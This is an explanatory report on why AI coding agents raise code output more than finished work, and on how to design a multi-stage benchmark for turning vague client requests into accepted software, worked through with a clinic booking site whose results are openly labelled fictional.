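Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, study outcomes closer to the finished project. They used records from 718 firms, covering code changes, calendars and work-tracking systems. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that had not yet adopted, and estimate how much each outcome changed after a firm introduced coding agents.

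| Outcome after adopting coding agents | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +30% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Saved code changes (commits) | +20% |
| Completed issues, and completed projects or features | Small increases, not statistically significant |

The firms wrote far more code, but the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished output. Chen and Stratton attribute this gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision. At the clinic's software company, for example, two developers might produce changes for the booking site faster than their one senior colleague could read them.

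Firms weren't chosen at random to receive agents, so the results depend on the assumption that early and late adopters would otherwise have changed in the same way. Chen and Stratton argue that security checks and legal approval delay adoption for reasons that have little to do with a firm's growth. Firms might also have started putting more work into each issue, but Chen and Stratton found no sign that the typical issue had become longer. The data ends in March 2026, and firms may since have changed how they review code. But even a gain of 12% would be well below the growth in code.

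A model that METR (2026) uses for AI researchers shows how the rest of a job limits the benefit of faster coding. Let β be the share of working time that went on coding before AI, and g the factor by which AI speeds coding up. The overall speed-up is

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

where σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work. Suppose coding is 30% of the clinic's project and AI makes it three times as fast, while the interviews, design discussions and review take as long as before.

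| How far extra code can replace other work | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| Not at all (σ close to 0) | 1.25 |
| To some extent (σ close to 1) | 1.39 |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 1.60 |

In the first row, coding on a 100-hour project drops from 30 hours to 10 and the other 70 hours stay the same, so the total is 80 hours and the speed-up is 1.25. If coding were instant, the project would still take 70 hours, a speed-up of only 1.43. If heavier review added 10 hours to the 80, as the results from firms suggest could happen, the speed-up would fall to 1.11.

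The other rows are plausible because code that is quick to produce can partly replace an interview. The developer could build three rough booking pages in an afternoon and let the receptionist try them, which might reveal missing requirements faster than a conversation would. METR doesn't know the right value of σ for AI research and tries a range. For software projects, σ probably varies with the client, since some people can explain what they need only after they have seen a version that is wrong.

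OpenAI expects a similar limit in its own work. The September edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers write more code and run more experiments, but says overall progress probably won't keep pace because research has many other bottlenecks.

AI can also speed up a task without making the work more valuable. METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI for technical work and asked separately how much faster they finished tasks and how much more valuable their work had become to them, their team or its leaders. Suppose an agent lets the clinic's developer add an export feature in one hour instead of five. The task went five times as fast, but if the developer would never have built the feature by hand and nobody at the clinic uses it, the project is an hour behind where it would have been without the agent.

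## A multi-stage test worked through, from first request to later change

Evaluators can detect wasted work like the unused export feature only if their test starts from what the clinic needs. The example below is such a test, with the clinic as one of 50 projects. Nobody has run it, and its scores, hours and prices are made up, but the results from named studies are real.

The test measures whether a model can turn a client's vague request into software the client accepts, and later change that software. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, recommend starting from a definition like this and measuring each part of the ability separately. Only about half of the 445 language-model benchmarks they reviewed came with evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended.

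### What the clinic's staff know

Researchers first spend two days at a clinic and record what the staff need on a private stakeholder sheet. They do this before anyone writes the grading checks, so that the needs are not copied from the grading material, as they partly were in ReqClarifyBench. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic source. It based 100 tasks on jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000, and drew the requirements from recorded conversations between clients and freelancers.

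The clinic's sheet has 40 atomic requirements. Ten apply to almost any booking site, and the model has to learn the other 30 from the staff. Twelve of the 40 are essential, which means the clinic would refuse a site without them.

| Entry on the sheet | Who knows it | How the model can learn it | How evaluators check the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visits last forty minutes, repeat visits fifteen | Receptionist | Ask how long visits last | Book a first visit at 9:00 and look for the next free slot at 9:40 |
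| One doctor works only on Tuesdays | Manager | Ask about the doctors' hours | Look for that doctor's slots on a Wednesday |
| The clinic takes at most two extra urgent patients a day | The receptionist wants no limit, and the manager decides | Notice the disagreement and ask the manager | Try to add a third |
| Patients can't see each other's appointments | Everyone expects it | General knowledge | Change the number in the page's web address |
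| The site may list doctors in any order | Nobody minds | No question needed | Accept any order |

The last entry is there because several specifications can be right.

### From the interview to acceptance

The model receives only the sentence "We need a website where patients can book appointments." It can ask up to 30 questions of two user simulators, which play the manager and the receptionist. Each simulator has only the entries its character would know, so the model also has to work out whom to ask.

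Simulators make mistakes, so another model checks every reply against the sheet before the interviewer sees it. In *SWE-Clar*, such a supervising model sent back 561 of 4,418 replies. Of those, 46.0% changed from wrong to right and 2.9% from right to wrong.

When the model ends the interview, the evaluators save the conversation and continue from two copies. In one copy, the model answers ten questions such as "How long is a first visit?" In the other, it writes the specification and builds the site. The copies stay separate because the question itself would reveal that visit length matters. Li, Wang and colleagues used the same arrangement and found that models incorrectly answered 2.8% to 6.4% of questions about requirements the client had fully stated.

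A model judge then compares the specification with the sheet, accepting any wording that would lead to the same behaviour. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave their judge a similar rule so that it would accept different but valid plans for a code change. Their judge agreed with people on 96% of 50 sampled judgements.

For acceptance, a browser agent runs the checks on the finished site. Two receptionists from other clinics also use the site for an hour, without knowing who or what built it, and note any problem the sheet doesn't cover. The simulators aren't used for acceptance, because Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that simulated customers gave uniformly positive feedback where real people were sometimes dissatisfied.

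| Step | What the evaluators record | Score | Fictional clinic result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Every question and reply | Share of the 30 staff requirements that came out | 25 of 30 |
| Understanding | Answers to ten questions in the separate copy | Share correct | 9 of 10 |
| Specification | Requirements covered, omitted, contradicted and invented | (covered − contradicted) / 40, with inventions listed separately | (36 − 1) / 40, or 0.88, and 4 inventions |
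| Build | Time, cost and an installation on a clean machine | Runs or doesn't | Runs, after 3 hours and $10 |
| Acceptance | Results of all the checks, and the receptionists' notes | Accepted if all 12 essential requirements and at least 85% of the other 28 work | 12 of 12 and 25 of 28, so accepted |

### A change that contradicts the specification

Six weeks later, the manager writes, "New patients fill in their forms at home now, so half an hour is enough for them." The model starts a new session with the site's code, its own specification and this message. It can question the manager again, and should, because the manager hasn't said whether the change applies to first visits already booked. Those visits stay at forty minutes, since the receptionist has planned the days around them.

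The evaluators book a new patient and check that the visit lasts thirty minutes, then open an older booking and check that it still lasts forty. They drop the original check for visit length and rerun the checks for the 36 other requirements that had worked. In the fictional result, the booking page offers thirty minutes but the doctors' diary still blocks out forty, because the model had entered the number separately in each. The change fails, even though the clinic had accepted the site.

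Evaluators can test whether the model's earlier design is part of the cause by making the same request on a reference site that experienced developers built from the sheet. *ChainSWE* made a similar comparison between correct code and an agent's own.

Evaluators can also give the model the updated requirements and see whether that is enough for it to make the change. *Take It From Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with requests made partway through existing projects. Six combinations of model and harness received the earlier conversation, the project's files and the new request, and delivered the complete change in an average of 4.95% of runs. When the correct updated requirements replaced the conversation, the average rose to 8.11%. Old features passed their checks in 91% of those runs, but the new request passed in 9%.

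At face value, these results mean that knowing the requirements hardly helped. But the 37 requests came from just seven projects, and the scores might be this low because the tests depended on details missing from the supplied requirements.

A change of mind could also cause trouble before any code exists. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same final requirements either directly or through a history in which, for example, one rule replaced another. The average success rate was almost identical, at 78.8% for the direct version and 78.7% for the histories. Yet in 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed on at least one of four equivalent histories. Chance could explain much of this. If an agent that can do the task still fails one run in ten, it will fail at least one of four runs 34% of the time. The clinic test would therefore also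 need repeated runs of the direct version, with thirty minutes in the specification from the start.

### Checking the test before using it

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a sound test. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should pass an attempt if and only if it solved the task. They found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, because some requests were impossible and doing nothing counted as the right response.

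To look for such errors, the evaluators run the clinic's checks on sites whose correct result they already know.

| Site | Correct result |
|---|---|
| An empty page | Rejected |
| The reference site | Accepted |
| A second good site with a different design | Accepted |
| Copies of the reference site with one deliberate fault each | The matching check fails |
| The reference site, left unchanged after the late request | The change fails |

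*SWE-Clar* includes a reference program, an equivalent alternative and a deliberately faulty version for every task. Each task has about five requirements, but the faulty version breaks only one, so it doesn't show whether the tests for the others would catch a fault.

Official guidance is still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards institute's request for comments on a draft, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, notes that tests of agents need extra care over reliability, the harness and the isolated environment. The clinic test uses the same harness, tools and time limit for every build it compares.

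### Finding the stage where projects fail

An acceptance rate of 60% doesn't show whether the other projects failed because of poor requirements or poor code. To find out, the evaluators build each project three times with the same coding agent, changing only what it receives. One build starts from the bare request, another from the model's own document and the third from the reference document, which contains the whole sheet. *SWE-Clar* made this kind of comparison, while ReqClarifyBench used three inputs that did not include a reference document.

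| Share of projects accepted | Fictional test, 50 projects | GPT-5.6 Luna, 100 tasks | GLM-5.3 Flash, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the bare request | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| After the model's own requirements work | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| From the full requirements | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Recovered by requirements work | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Remaining requirements shortfall | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
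| Shortfall in building | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

In the fictional test, the model's requirements work raises the score from 0.30 to 0.60. Better requirements could add another 0.20, bringing it to 0.80. If the checks are fair, the remaining 0.20 needed for a perfect score is lost in building. A team with these results would have equal reason to work on interviewing and on coding, since each could add up to 0.20.

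Clarification may improve results more in *SWE-Clar* than it would in a website project. The *SWE-Clar* tests run each program in a fixed way, and the agent has to learn some of the technical details of that setup from the client. A program built from the request alone could fail because it expects its input in a different format. The clinic test avoids most of this problem by using the site through a browser.

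Assigning each stage a fixed share of the blame would be misleading, because the stages interact. A perfect coding agent would score 1.00 with the reference document and perhaps 0.70 with the model's own, which would raise the requirements shortfall from 0.20 to 0.30. An agent too weak to use either document would score the same with both, which would reduce the shortfall to zero. Evaluators should therefore repeat the comparison with a second coding agent.

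The reference document might also help because it is better organised, rather than because it contains more. Fang and colleagues found that, on short problems, models did slightly worse with ideal clarifications than with the complete problem from the start. To separate the two effects, the evaluators can add the missing requirements to the model's document, correct the wrong ones, leave everything else alone and run another build from the result. If that build scores 0.78, the added and corrected requirements account for 0.18 of the 0.20 difference.

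Real projects also mix interviewing with building, while the clinic test ends the interview before coding begins. This limitation may matter less than it seems, because GPT-5.6 Luna's score on *SWE-Clar* fell from 49% to 26% when it could keep questioning the client while coding. However, Feng and colleagues got better results when requirements arrived in stages, and the clinic test will underrate a developer who relies on rough versions, because the receptionist never sees a draft.

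### Developers with and without AI

To test whether AI helps a developer, which none of these builds tests, the evaluators hire developers to do the same projects alone and with AI, with the same clients and checks.

| Who does the project | Share accepted (fictional) | Developer hours per project (fictional) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 0.50 | 16 |
| Developer with AI | 0.70 | 10 |
| AI alone | 0.60 | 0 |

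AI assistance raises acceptance by 0.20 and saves six hours. The AI alone scores 0.10 higher than the developer alone, so the developer's ten hours add only the other 0.10. A company that compared only the two rows with developers might attribute the whole 0.20 gain to the partnership.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers on other kinds of work and found that people with generative AI did better than people alone, by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. The tasks varied too widely for either average to predict what would happen at the clinic, but the results are a good reason to include all three rows.

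No developer does the same project twice, because someone who has done the clinic project already knows about the forty minutes. The evaluators assign the projects and randomly choose which ones allow AI. This reduces the selection effects seen in METR's trials but doesn't remove them.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, recommends that reports comparing AI with humans should give the number of participants, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's. These details would be useful here too, because the same AI would look very different beside a skilled web developer than beside a recent graduate.

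### How many projects the test needs

With only the clinic, evaluators could see how a model fails but not how often. For a share p of n independent projects, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. At a 50% acceptance rate, 50 projects give √(0.25/50), or 0.071, so the interval is about 14 points either way. According to Bean and colleagues, only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

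Running the same 50 projects again removes only part of this uncertainty. Let V be the variation in difficulty between projects, W the average variation between runs of the same project, and K the number of runs of each. Then

SE = √((V + W/K) / n)

In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6.

| Projects | Runs of each | 95% interval, in points either way |
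|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 14 |
| 50 | 4 | 10 |
| 50 | Unlimited | 8 |
| 200 | 1 | 7 |

Two hundred different projects therefore give a narrower interval than any number of runs on the same 50. If each project always passed or always failed, extra runs wouldn't narrow the interval at all. The projects also have to differ from one another, because ten booking sites with similar rules would tend to succeed or fail together. On one reading test with groups of related questions, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error.

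Comparing builds of the same projects can be more precise than treating the two sets of builds as unrelated. Suppose 12 projects pass only with the reference document and 2 pass only with the model's own, which gives the difference of 0.20, or 20 points. The interval runs from 2 to 38 points if the sets are treated as unrelated, but from 6 to 34 if they are compared project by project. The requirements shortfall is then clearly above zero, but the test can't show whether it is larger than the shortfall in building.

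In its report AI 800-3, NIST recommends statistical models that also estimate the difficulty of each item. These models can extract more information from the same results, but they can't provide information about kinds of project that the test leaves out.

### Real clients and a cheaper version

The simulated manager may be more helpful than a real one, and Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent's score can change by nine points depending on which model plays the user. The researchers therefore repeat the interviews for ten of the 50 projects with people from the original workplaces. Ten projects are enough to reveal a large difference, such as a model learning half as much from real staff, but too few to detect a difference of nine points.

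The developers are the largest expense. Each of the 50 projects takes 16 hours for a developer working alone and 10 hours for one working with AI. That makes 1,300 hours, which would cost $130,000 at $100 an hour. A cheaper version could leave out the developers, the real clients and the visiting receptionists. It would keep the three builds and the late change for each of the 50 projects, which makes 200 runs. At $10 per run plus $15 for grading, these would cost $5,000. The $10 is plausible because the coding agents in *SWE-Clar* cost between about $0.10 and $11 per task, not counting the models that played the client and graded the answers.

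The cheaper version can still compare models and show whether requirements or building limits their performance. But it can't measure uplift, and nobody who has worked at a reception desk will have tried the sites. Cutting the number of projects to ten instead would be a worse way to save money, because the confidence interval would widen to about plus or minus 31 points.

Evaluators could skip another 100 runs by building only from the model's own document and having a judge read each failure. In *SWE-RPG*, a model judge named the earliest stage at which each failed attempt went wrong, and it matched people's verdict in 46 of 50 cases. For most combinations of model and harness, the judge traced more failures to requirements than to planning or coding. But the earliest mistake isn't always what caused the failure. If the clinic's specification omits the doctor who works only on Tuesdays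 and the finished site won't start, the judge would trace the failure to the specification, even though a site built from the reference document might not start either.
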